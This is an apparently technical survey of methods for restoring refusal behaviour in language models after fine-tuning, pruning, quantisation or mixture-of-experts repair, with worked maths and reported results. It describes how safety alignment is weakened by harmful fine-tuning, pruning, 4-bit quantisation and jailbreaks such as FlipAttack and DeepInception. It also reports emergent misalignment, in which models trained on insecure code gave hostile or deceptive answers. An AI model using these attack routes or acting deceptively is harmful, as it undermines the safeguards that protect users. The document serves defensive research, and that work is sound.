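The first two studies don't contradict each other. Li, Si and colleagues tried a prompt that reminds the model to be responsible, a steering method, and Safe LoRA, which projects the adapter's changes onto directions considered safe. (They also list Vaccine, but it prepares a model before customisation.) None of these repairs trains the damaged model on a refusal. Their evidence supports only the conclusion that these repairs fell short, even when the damage was mild.

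They proposed preventing the damage instead. Their method, also called SaLoRA, adds a fixed matrix that stops the new adapter from changing the layer's output along the directions most active on harmful prompts. With a rank-16 adapter on Llama-2-chat-7B, harmful answers rose to 3.5%, compared with 24% for ordinary LoRA. Arazzi and colleagues couldn't reproduce this advantage in the fields they tested, where attack success was 54.5% with SaLoRA and 54.1% without it.

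Zhang and colleagues' results conflict with those of the retest. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B trained on up to 1,000 harmful examples, but repairing the model with one example removed all the harm in the first study and almost none in the worst case of the second. The choice of test prompts can't fully explain the difference, because the same repair got a perfect score on StrongREJECT after the ShadowAlignment damage. The amount of harmful data doesn't clearly explain it either, because Zhang and colleagues found the damage from 1,000 examples as easy to repair as the damage from 100. In the retest, the larger datasets also came from different sources, so the effects of size and content can't be separated.

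The strength of the customer's training may matter more. The retest used full retraining with a learning rate two and a half times the one in Zhang and colleagues' repair. Ten small updates might reverse a slight shift in the weights but not a large one. The retest also found a side effect that the original study did not. The repair cut the accuracy of a Llama model customised with harmless database examples from 81% to 19%.

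One-example repair can therefore work, but it is unreliable when the provider doesn't know how the customer's data changed the model. It took only 15 seconds in the retest, so a provider loses little time by trying it first. The provider would then have to test the repaired model on independent harmful prompts and on the customer's own task, and use a stronger patch if either test failed.

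## What can be repaired when the sparse structure is fixed?

Repairs to customised models could change almost any weight, but sometimes a repair can change only some of them. In a pruned model, a developer has set many weights to zero to save memory and computation, and the savings last only while those weights stay at zero. In other cases every weight is in use, but the engineer wants to change only some of them, usually those that seem to matter most for safety. A mixture-of-experts model divides each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A repair to such a model may have to leave most of the experts, or the router, unchanged.

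A mask describes the limit on repairs to a pruned model or a chosen set of weights. The mask is a matrix M of the same size as the weight matrix, with a 1 wherever a weight may be non-zero (or may change) and a 0 everywhere else.

### Why an ordinary LoRA update fills in the zeros

Suppose pruning has left a matrix W with two zeros, and a rank-1 adapter has column B = (1, 2) and row A = (1, −1).

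| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| W, pruned | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |
| BA, the adapter's change | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| W + BA | 3, −1 | 2, 1 |
| M, the mask | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| W + M ⊙ BA | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

Computing BA multiplies every number in B by every number in A, so the result normally has no zeros. Merging it into W gives four non-zero weights instead of two. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so M ⊙ BA removes the changes that would fill in the zeros in W.

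Keeping the adapter separate avoids the problem because W never changes. The operator must merge it only when the serving software doesn't support adapters, or when the extra computation would cancel out the time saved by pruning.

Masking also alters what the adapter does. For the input (1, 1), BA adds (0, 0) to the layer's output, but M ⊙ BA adds (1, −2). An engineer who masks a finished adapter therefore gets a change that training never tested. The remedy is to keep the mask in place during training, so that the loss reflects the weights the model will really use:

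W′ = W + M ⊙ (BA)

If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W′, the gradient for B is (M ⊙ G)Aᵀ, so the entries of G outside the mask do not affect training. In the example, BA has rank 1 but the masked change has rank 2, so the change can no longer be written as the product of the two thin matrices that make LoRA files small.

### Putting pruned weights back

Pruning can cause the safety failure in the first place, because the usual methods keep the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks. Wanda, a common method, gives each weight the score

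score = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖

where ‖xⱼ‖ measures how large the weight's input is across a sample of text. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 20 scores 2 and survives longer than a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 2, which scores 1.

*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights from the language part of six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and had 7 to 11 billion parameters. Their attack success rates, averaged over two test sets, rose by about 3 to 15 points.

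The repair, HSR, needs a copy of the original model. It starts with the attention heads, the parallel attention units in each layer. HSR switches off one head at a time by multiplying part of it by a number close to zero, runs harmful prompts through the model, and measures the angles between the main directions of the activations with and without the head. It selects the heads whose removal shifts these directions most.

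Within those heads, HSR scores every weight twice, once on harmful prompts with refusals and once on harmless prompts with ordinary answers. (Much of this research calls a single weight a "neuron".) It then restores the original values of the weights in this set:

(top q% for safety ∩ top p_max% for usefulness) − top p% for usefulness

At 50% sparsity, pruning keeps the top 50% of weights ranked by usefulness, so p is 50. One setting for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral used q = 35 and p_max = 70. HSR then restored pruned weights that ranked in the top 35% for safety and between the top 50% and the top 70% for usefulness.

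The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model. Before pruning, its attack success rate was 6.8% and its usefulness score, the average of two image-understanding tests, was 85.9.

| Weights removed | Attack success, pruned → HSR | Share of lost safety recovered | Usefulness, pruned → HSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.7 → 10.0 | 17% | 82.8 → 82.7 |
| 50% | 22.2 → 16.8 | 35% | 76.1 → 77.3 |
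| 60% | 27.1 → 25.6 | 7% | 48.2 → 63.4 |

HSR worked best at 50% sparsity, where it restored fewer than two of every million pruned weights. Li, Yi and colleagues suggest that the model had little lost safety to recover at 40% and had lost too much at 60% for a small repair to help. The 15-point gain in usefulness at 60% is surprisingly large for such a small intervention. They attribute it to weights that are important for safety also contributing to general ability, which becomes noticeable once a model has lost most of that ability.

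Recovery varied widely between models. At 50% sparsity, HSR restored all the safety that LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral had lost, but only about 15% of what the Llama 3 version of LLaVA-NeXT had lost. The evidence on text-only models is thin. Pruning raised the number of unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B from 4 to 23 out of 100, and HSR reduced it to 19. For Qwen2.5-7B, the number rose from 0 to 6 with pruning and fell to 4 with HSR.

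There is also only weak evidence that restoring individually chosen weights makes a model safer than restoring whole heads. On 500 test prompts, the two methods differed by two unsafe answers for Qwen2.5-VL and by one for the Llama 3 version of LLaVA-NeXT. The clearer advantage of choosing individual weights is that it restores far fewer of them. In Qwen2.5-VL, restoring whole heads brought back 650 times as many weights.

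HSR restores some pruned weights, so it doesn't keep the sparse structure fixed. This matters most for the 2:4 pattern, which keeps two of every four neighbouring weights so that ordinary hardware can run the pruned model faster. HSR lowered Qwen2-VL's attack success rate from 23.4% to 19.9% after 2:4 pruning, but every weight it restores gives some group of four a third non-zero value, which breaks the pattern. An operator could store the restored weights separately and add their effect while the model runs, but the repair would then rely on weights outside the fixed structure. A strict repair would train only the surviving weights. HSR doesn't do this, so its results don't show how much safety such training could recover.

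Setting more weights to zero always preserves the existing zeros. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat by removing the weights that mattered least for refusals. The model became slightly more resistant to attacks that alter how the software picks tokens, while removing weights at random made it less safe and much less accurate. However, they started from an unpruned model, and a pruned one has fewer weights to spare.

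### Q-resafe: training a chosen set of weights

Quantisation can weaken refusals too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that one method of storing Llama-2-7B-Chat at 4 bits raised its attack success rate from 0.3% to 42.3%, although the examples used to guide the quantisation were harmless. Their repair aims to change only the weights that matter for safety:

Q = Q⁰ + Quant(M ⊙ AB)

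- Q⁰ holds the quantised weights before the repair, and Q holds them afterwards.
- AB is the adapter's change. It is the same kind of product as BA above, with the names of the thin matrices swapped.
- M is 1 for the weights chosen as important for safety and 0 for the rest.
- Quant rounds the masked change to the low-precision format of Q⁰, so a very small change can disappear.

Q-resafe chooses weights by scoring each one as the absolute value of the weight times the gradient of the loss for that weight. This score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Training then uses DPO, with the pre-quantisation model's answer as the preferred one and the quantised model's answer as the rejected one. Q-resafe rescores the weights and picks a new set every 1,000 steps.

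Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that training could update in the 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Share updated | Attack success | MT-Bench (helpfulness) | Hours on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% (default) | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 | 2.1 |

Updating 60% of the weights made the model nearly as safe as updating all of them and took a little over half the time. The table doesn't support the argument for the mask, which is that leaving weights unchanged protects the model's usefulness, because helpfulness rose steadily with the share of weights updated, up to 100%. The table also has no row for a random 60% of the weights, so it can't show whether the scores picked the right ones.

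Q-resafe's default setting is not a small change either. Its adapters have rank 2,048, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, A and B together contain exactly as many trainable numbers as the matrix has weights. Q-resafe mainly saves time. In a separate comparison, it reached the same 2.4% attack success rate as ordinary DPO on a model quantised with QLoRA, but took 1.2 hours instead of 3.8.

The published algorithm also departs from the formula, which masks the product of A and B. It masks the updates to A and B separately and then multiplies the two matrices, which isn't equivalent in general. In the small example above, a rank-1 adapter can change both diagonal weights only if all four of its numbers are non-zero, which also changes the two off-diagonal weights. The software also picks a new set of weights every 1,000 steps, so a weight can change early in training and keep that change after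 it drops out of the set. Q-resafe therefore concentrates training on certain weights but doesn't guarantee that the others stay fixed. Where hardware makes the others unchangeable, an engineer would have to mask the product itself.

Chen and colleagues also tried a version without training, which stores the important weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4. Under one attack on the decoding settings, this reduced the attack success rate from 42.4% to 25.0%, about the same as the unquantised model's 25.1%. But if 60% of the weights were treated as important, as is the default, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose much of the benefit of quantisation.

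### NLSR: transplanting weights from a safer adapter

Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *NLSR*, copy weights instead of training them. They repaired versions of Llama-3-8B that customers had customised with adapters on data containing some harmful examples. The provider first needs a reference adapter that is safer than the original. It trains one adapter by supervised fine-tuning (W₀) and a safer one by preference training (Wₐ), then continues in the same direction:

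W_ref = Wₐ + β(Wₐ − W₀)

If a number in the adapter is 0.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.3 after preference training, β = 1 gives 0.4.

To select the weights, NLSR runs refusals through each layer of the reference model and finds the main directions of the layer's output. It removes the part of the adapter that doesn't contribute to these directions and marks the largest 20% of the remaining numbers. It then compares the marked numbers in the customer's adapter with those in the reference. It picks layers to repair at random, giving higher probability to those where the marked numbers differ most. In each chosen layer, it replaces the customer's marked numbers with the reference's and leaves the rest unchanged.

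Yi and colleagues customised the model to classify film reviews, using data in which 5% of the examples were harmful. When the model's original safety training had used preferences, NLSR reduced harmful answers from 55–62% to 17–32%, depending on the type of preference training. Accuracy on the reviews hardly changed. On school maths, harmful answers fell from 53.2% to 15.4%, and accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.6%.

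In a model whose only safety training was supervised fine-tuning, the method reduced harmful answers only from 53.3% to 46.6%. Yi and colleagues conclude that this training builds weaker safety into the weights. The formula may also explain the small effect. If Wₐ is itself the supervised adapter, then Wₐ − W₀ is zero, and the reference is no safer than the model it is supposed to repair.

Like Q-resafe, NLSR marks entries in the adapter's thin matrices. Transplanting a fifth of those entries can change nearly every weight in a layer once the adapter is merged, so NLSR wouldn't preserve a pruned model's zeros even though it copies selectively.

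### Can safety be separated from everything else?

All these methods assume that some weights matter much more for safety than for other abilities. The main early evidence came from Wei and colleagues, who scored each weight in Llama-2-Chat on refusals and on ordinary instructions, then selected those that ranked high only for refusals. In the 7B model, removing weights selected this way, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the success rate of attacks from zero to over 90%. The model's average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before removal and roughly 38% for guessing. The 13B model showed a similar pattern.

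Excluding the weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions was essential. Removing the top-ranked weights for refusals without this step reduced accuracy to about 35%, no better than guessing. Many of the weights that matter most for refusing are therefore also needed to produce sensible text.

Protecting the few weights that are necessary for refusals may not be enough to preserve them. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights that ranked highest for safety. After 50 examples, the attack success rate was 91% with nothing frozen and 85% with 67% of the weights frozen. They suggest that training created new routes around the original safety mechanism. A purely local repair is therefore less attractive, because the failure may not come from damage to the weights that originally produced the refusals.

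Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) challenged the assumption more directly in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. In four experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they looked for safety in directions, meaning combinations of many weights, instead of in single weights.

They began with the weight change that turned each base model into a safety-trained one, and took its strongest directions as the candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either maths or harmful answers and measured how much of each weight change lay within the subspace. For example, if a change is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the part inside is (3, 0), which accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the harmful change than of the maths change, but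 the shares were about the same, and no higher than for random directions. However, keeping only the part of the change inside the subspace preserved more of the maths skill after maths training, and more of the harmfulness after harmful training, than keeping an equal share in random directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues next tested a repair. They trained models on a mix of 20% harmful answers and 80% maths, then tried to filter the harm out of the resulting change to the model by removing directions from it. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. In Qwen2.5-3B, training had raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing half the directions lowered accuracy to 65% and harmfulness to 1.69, which reversed about two thirds of the gain in maths and about 58% of the increase in harm.

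They then compared the main directions of the different changes. The greatest overlap was between maths and harmful training. When they replaced general safety training with training on safe answers alone, the greatest overlap was between maths and safety training. If safety had its own subspace, safety training and harmful training should have overlapped most, since they push the same behaviour in opposite ways.

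The last experiment compared activations on maths problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those on the maths problems.

This last result is compatible with the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts both vary between −10 and 10 on one axis, while on a second axis harmful prompts are always at 1 and harmless ones at 0. Both sets vary mainly along the first axis, so comparing their main directions of variation shows almost complete overlap. The second axis still separates the prompts perfectly, and steering methods need only an axis like this.

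The results on weights are a more serious problem for repairs, especially for methods that filter a finished change, such as Safe LoRA, because filtering removes everything else in the same directions. They are less of a problem for training a chosen set of weights with a loss that rewards both refusals and ordinary answers, since this doesn't require safety to be separate from other skills. Ponkshe and colleagues trained only one useful skill, maths, so a skill that shares less with safety training might be easier to keep.

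### Repairing some of the experts

A mixture-of-experts model seems to have parts that can be changed separately. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them for each token, so an engineer could in principle find the experts that produce harmful answers and retrain only those. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE-1B-7B (64 experts per layer) and Mixtral-8x7B (8 per layer).

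Their method, RASA, uses pairs of prompts with the same harmful purpose. The model refuses the plain version and answers the jailbreak version. For each expert e, the software calculates

Δₑ = P(e active | jailbreak) − P(e active | plain request)

An expert that is active for 30% of the jailbreaks and 10% of the plain requests scores 0.20. RASA selects the highest-scoring experts, about 10% to 15% of those in each layer, and alternates between two steps. In the expert step, it freezes the router and trains the selected experts to refuse the jailbreaks. In the router step, it freezes the experts and trains the router to treat jailbreaks as it treats plain requests, by lowering

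KL( p_plain ‖ p_jailbreak )

averaged over the layers, where each p is the average probability that the router gives to each expert.

The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks each model resisted and the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts it refused. FlipAttack scrambles the text of a request, DeepInception hides the request in nested stories, and the third attack rewrites it persuasively.

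| Model and repair | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, none | 47 | 10 | 24 | 17 |
| OLMoE, all three attacks | 100 | 100 | 98 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, none | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, FlipAttack only | 100 | 50 | 18 | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, persuasion only | 0 | 6 | 100 | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, all three attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24 |

RASA stops the attacks it trains on but generalizes poorly to others. The Qwen model trained against persuasion resisted none of the FlipAttack prompts. The limited overlap between the experts selected for different attacks helps explain this. For any two attacks on OLMoE, the shared experts made up only 31% to 38% of all those selected for either. That is well above the 7% expected by chance, but training against one attack still leaves many of the other's experts unrepaired.

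Retraining every weight on a single attack protected against the others much better, but largely because the models refused so many prompts. The fully retrained Qwen models refused 50% to 97% of the harmless prompts. RASA caused far less over-refusal, though Qwen models trained with it on all three attacks still over-refused at nearly five times the original rate.

Liang and colleagues argue that full retraining takes a shortcut, sending jailbreaks to experts that already refuse instead of repairing the ones that don't. To test this, they forced the retrained OLMoE models to use the original model's choice of experts while reading each prompt. Resistance to the three attacks fell from 99–100% to 54–61% in the fully retrained model, but only from 100% to 94–96% in the model trained with RASA. The test favours RASA because RASA trains the router to stay close to its original choices, while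 full retraining lets the experts and the router adapt to each other. Still, it shows that much of the safety from full retraining depended on the new routing.

A more direct test supports the choice of experts. When Liang and colleagues restored the original weights of the selected experts in a repaired OLMoE model, resistance fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model raised resistance from 10% to 74%. In this model, a limited set of experts accounts for most of the repair, even though those experts also process ordinary text.

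Training the router alone failed. OLMoE then resisted only 18% of FlipAttack prompts, fewer than before the repair. Training the experts alone worked fairly well, but over-refusal rose in four of six combinations of model and attack, by up to 12 percentage points. It stayed the same in one and fell by 2 points in the other. Liang and colleagues attribute the rise to harmless requests being routed more often to experts that have learned to refuse. The router step seems to help, but the average difference is only about 4 points.

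### Why a frozen router still changes its choices

Harmless requests can drift in this way even when the router's weights stay the same. A router scores each expert by multiplying its weights Θ by the incoming activation x, then picks the experts with the highest scores. Suppose the first expert's score is the first number in x and the second expert's score is the second number. The activation (0.6, 0.5) goes to the first expert. If a repair to an earlier layer changes the activation to (0.5, 0.6), it goes to the second expert instead.

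Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B in *GRIP*. They used unlearning, which means training a model to lose specific knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. They compared the experts each layer chose before and after training, on questions the model was supposed to keep answering. They define routing stability as the number of experts chosen both times divided by the number chosen at least once. If a layer chooses eight experts each time and six stay the same, its routing stability is 6/10, or 0.6.

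| Treatment of the router | Correct on cyberattack questions | Correct on questions to keep | Routing stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change | 26% | 35% | 0.43 |
| Weights frozen | 26% | 32% | 0.57 |
| GRIP, limits during training | 24% | 65% | 0.96 |
| GRIP, correction after training | 28% | 66% | 0.99 |

With its weights frozen, the router still replaced about two of every eight experts, and the model lost as much useful knowledge as it did with no restriction. GRIP lets the router change but protects its choices. During training, it allows only those changes to an expert's row of Θ that leave its score the same on retained questions that used the expert, and that don't raise its score enough to be newly chosen on the others. The alternative is to train without limits and then solve for router weights that give the new activations their old scores:

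Θ_new X_new ≈ Θ_old X_old

Each column of X is the activation for one retained example. This correction adds 21% to the training time, while applying the limits during training adds 71%.

A patch that strengthens refusals might cause less drift than the unlearning method in this test, which deliberately pushes activations away from their usual values. But any change to an early expert still alters what later routers receive. Zhu and colleagues could correct the drift only because they could rewrite the router. An engineer who can change some experts but not the router would have to keep the activations on ordinary prompts close to their old values during training, then check which experts those prompts use.

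## Why do restricted fixes need larger changes to each weight?

A repair limited to a few experts or a few weights must change the model's behaviour as much as a repair spread over the whole model, so each weight it adjusts usually has to change more. For small changes, a short calculation gives the size of this effect.

### The smallest change that works

Take a number that measures the behaviour in need of repair, such as how much higher the model scores "I" (the start of a refusal) than "Sure" after a harmful request. The gradient g lists how fast this refusal score rises as each weight increases. If δ lists the changes to the weights, and all of them are small, then

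change in score ≈ g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Suppose the score must rise by c, and the engineer may change only the weights in a set S. Let g_S be the gradient entries for those weights and ‖g_S‖ its length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g_S · δ can't exceed ‖g_S‖ times ‖δ‖, so any change that achieves the repair has a length of at least c/‖g_S‖. A change that points in the same direction as g_S reaches this minimum:

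δ_S = c · g_S / ‖g_S‖², with length c / ‖g_S‖

Removing weights from S either shortens g_S or leaves its length unchanged, so the smallest repair either gets longer or stays the same length. Each weight still in S changes by ‖g‖²/‖g_S‖² times as much as it would in the unrestricted repair.

Here are three repairs that each raise the score by 1:

| Weights that may change | Gradient of each | Change to each | Total length |
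|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100 of them | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 more influential ones | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the second row, only a hundredth of the weights change, so each moves a hundred times as far and the total length is ten times as great. In the third row, choosing influential weights brings the total length back to 1, but each of them still moves further than it would in an unrestricted repair. If the other 9,900 weights have a gradient of 0.01 and may change too, the influential ones need to move by only about 0.05.

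Ordinary training doesn't minimise the length of the change. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradients so that in stable training each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. If every weight moves by the same amount, that amount must be c divided by the sum of the absolute gradients. The table stays the same, but the comparison changes for the influential weights, which move by 0.1 when only they may change and by about 0.009 when all 10,000 may. The restriction therefore increases their movement by a factor of eleven, compared with two for the shortest change.

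LoRA restricts the directions in which a weight matrix can change, instead of which individual weights can change. The same formula applies to the part of the gradient that lies along the permitted directions. At the start of training, matrix B is zero and matrix A is random, so a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix captures on average 16/4,096, or 1/256, of the gradient's squared length. The smallest change needed is then about 16 times as long as without the restriction. The gap narrows as training turns A towards more useful directions. Mou and colleagues' measurements fit this account, since their safety adapter moved the weights of most layers farther than full retraining did. But the two patches also blocked different shares of attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

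### What happens to other behaviour?

A second behaviour, such as the model's willingness to answer a harmless question about bleach, might have a gradient of +0.002 on half of the 10,000 weights and −0.002 on the other half. The unrestricted repair moves every weight by 0.01, so the effects on the two halves cancel and the second behaviour does not change. A repair confined to 100 weights from the positive half moves each by 1 and shifts the second behaviour by 100 × 1 × 0.002 = 0.2.

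Better training on those 100 weights can't remove this side effect. Each weight contributes 0.01 times its change to the refusal score, so the changes must add up to 100. The second behaviour then shifts by 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, no matter how training divides the changes among the weights. Adding harmless questions to the training data would only force a trade-off between the two goals. To reduce the shift without that trade-off, the engineer has to let training change a different set of weights. With 50 from each half, the shift is zero, and with 100 chosen at random, it is typically around 0.02 in either direction.

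Restriction protects the second behaviour when that behaviour barely depends on the permitted weights. Suppose its gradient is 0.002 on 5,000 weights and zero on the rest. The unrestricted repair shifts it by 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.1, while a repair confined to 100 of the other weights doesn't shift it at all. In general, if h is the gradient of the second behaviour, the smallest repair within S shifts that behaviour by at most

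c · ‖h_S‖ / ‖g_S‖

To limit the damage, an engineer should therefore look for weights where g is large and h is small. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) ranks whole layers this way for unlearning. It divides the length of each layer's gradient on the material to forget by the length of its gradient on the material to keep.

Results on Llama-3.2-1B show how much the choice of layers matters. On a scale from 0 to 10, the original model scored 5.80 for memory of the unwanted facts and 2.90 for knowledge it should keep. Updating four high-ranking layers in the middle and later parts of the model reduced unwanted memory to 1.42 and left useful knowledge at 2.91. Updating the first four layers reduced unwanted memory only to 4.80 and lowered useful knowledge to 2.05. Both repairs could change the same number of layers, so the number of weights alone can't explain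 the difference.

Such a ranking protects only the behaviours that the engineer measured. It may also fail to protect the model's responses to harmless requests that resemble those triggering the failure, because the model probably handles both with many of the same weights. PatchBench tests these harmless requests.

### When the changes are no longer small

The calculation assumes that the gradient stays the same while the weights move. A better approximation adds a term for curvature:

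change in score ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The extra term grows with the square of the change, so if the curvature is similar in every direction, a repair ten times as long has an error a hundred times as large. This is a particular problem for restricted repairs, because they need longer changes.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes one source of this error. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a ReLU's input is wx − 1, with x = 0.8. At w = 1 the input is −0.2, so the output is zero. The gradient for w is also zero, so the linear account predicts that changing w will have no effect. But at w = 2 the unit outputs 0.6. Raising w makes the unit respond more steeply to x and lowers the value of x at which it switches on from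 1 to 0.5. Llama models use a smoother function than ReLU, so their units switch on gradually, but a large change can still activate units that a small one would leave almost inactive.

These two effects make it NP-hard to repair even one layer exactly, so no known method is fast in every case. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this difficulty by running two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The second contains the repair and calculates the values. The output is then an exactly linear function of changes to any one layer of the second copy, so linear programming can find the smallest change that meets every requirement. The size of a change can be measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the weights or by the largest change to any one weight.

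Their small worked example shows the cost of restriction without any approximation. A network has one input and one output. For an input of 0.5, the repair must bring the output from −0.5 to between −1 and −0.8. For an input of 1.5, it must bring the output from −1 to between −0.2 and 0. Three numbers in the layer matter, and if they change by a, b and d, the outputs are

output for 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5a

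output for 1.5 = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + d

The first requirement means that a must be at least 0.6. The second then means that 1.5b + d must be at least 1.7. If all three numbers can change, setting b and d to 0.68 limits the largest change to 0.68. If d has to stay fixed, b must change by 1.13. If b has to stay fixed, d must change by 1.7.

Sotoudeh and Thakur keep the change small to limit what they call drawdown, where a network loses what it learned from its original data as it learns to handle the faulty inputs. They report that their repairs also corrected similar faulty inputs and avoided significant drawdown. But the guarantee covers only the size of the weight change and the inputs listed in the requirements, not the network's other behaviour. In the example with 10,000 weights, even the smallest change to the 100 permitted weights shifted the second behaviour by 0.2.

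The method is also hard to apply to refusals. For images, it can cover infinitely many inputs at once if they lie along a straight line, such as every amount of fog between a clear picture and a foggy one. No such line passes through all the ways of wording a dangerous request.

### Narrow and general solutions

The same geometry suggests why training on a narrow task can have broad effects. Suppose the target behaviour has gradient (4, 3) over two weights, and another behaviour has gradient (1, 0). The shortest change that shifts the target by 1 is (0.16, 0.12), which has length 0.2 and also shifts the other behaviour by 0.16. To shift only the target, the change must leave the first weight fixed, so it has to be (0, 0.33), which is two thirds longer. Ruling out side effects can never make the shortest change shorter, so training that favours small changes will tend to cause side effects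 unless the loss penalises them.

The best-known case of broad side effects is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) proposes that LoRA contributes to this. A small adapter has little room to build features specific to insecure code, so training may instead strengthen an existing "persona" that would write such code and also behave badly elsewhere.

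If this is right, misalignment should be highest at intermediate ranks. A very small adapter would learn too little to have much effect, and a very large one would have room to learn the task on its own. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. Higher ranks learned the coding task better, and average misalignment peaked at about rank 50.

The evidence for the explanation is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. Some misalignment remained at high ranks, where the explanation predicts little or none. The adapters above rank 192 ran on a 4-bit model to save memory, and there was no fully retrained model for comparison. Cundy measured behaviour and the loss on held-out examples of insecure code but not the length of the weight changes, so the experiment doesn't test whether the broad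 solution was the shorter one.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to reach a narrower solution. No strong run had better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that a new schedule isn't enough to make training specific, but it leaves open whether a different loss or different data would be. For a safety patch, the equivalent of a broad solution is a general reluctance to answer, which stops the original failure but also causes over-refusal.

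### Reinforcement learning changes few stored weights

Reinforcement learning can leave most weights unchanged even when all of them are free to move, which at first seems to contradict the calculation. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. DPO, which they count as reinforcement learning, left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were sparse but not low-rank, so they differ in form from what a small LoRA adapter can produce.

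Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, once with DPO and once with PRIME, a method that rewards individual reasoning steps. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights matched the fully trained model to within 0.00001, and with PRIME 90.5% did. Freezing most of the model therefore had not forced the remaining weights to change noticeably more. Average test scores rose slightly, from 40.3 to 41.9 with DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 with PRIME.

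This fits the formula, since freezing a weight removes only the contribution that weight would have made. Mukherjee and colleagues chose which weights to train by seeing which ones changed in a complete training run, so the ones they froze would have contributed very little. An engineer who has to choose the weights in advance doesn't have this information. An earlier run on the same model helps only partly. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

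Miahi and Belilovsky later found that the weights that looked frozen were still receiving gradients. In five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the weights that the model computes with stayed the same from one step to the next. They stayed the same because bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, drops any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so the weight would need around 26 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which small steps add up, but many weights never move far enough to change the bfloat16 value.

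In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the count with a test designed for bfloat16. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights in bfloat16, whichever algorithm is used. But most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, so it mainly reflects how small the changes are and doesn't prove that a small set of weights is enough for the task.

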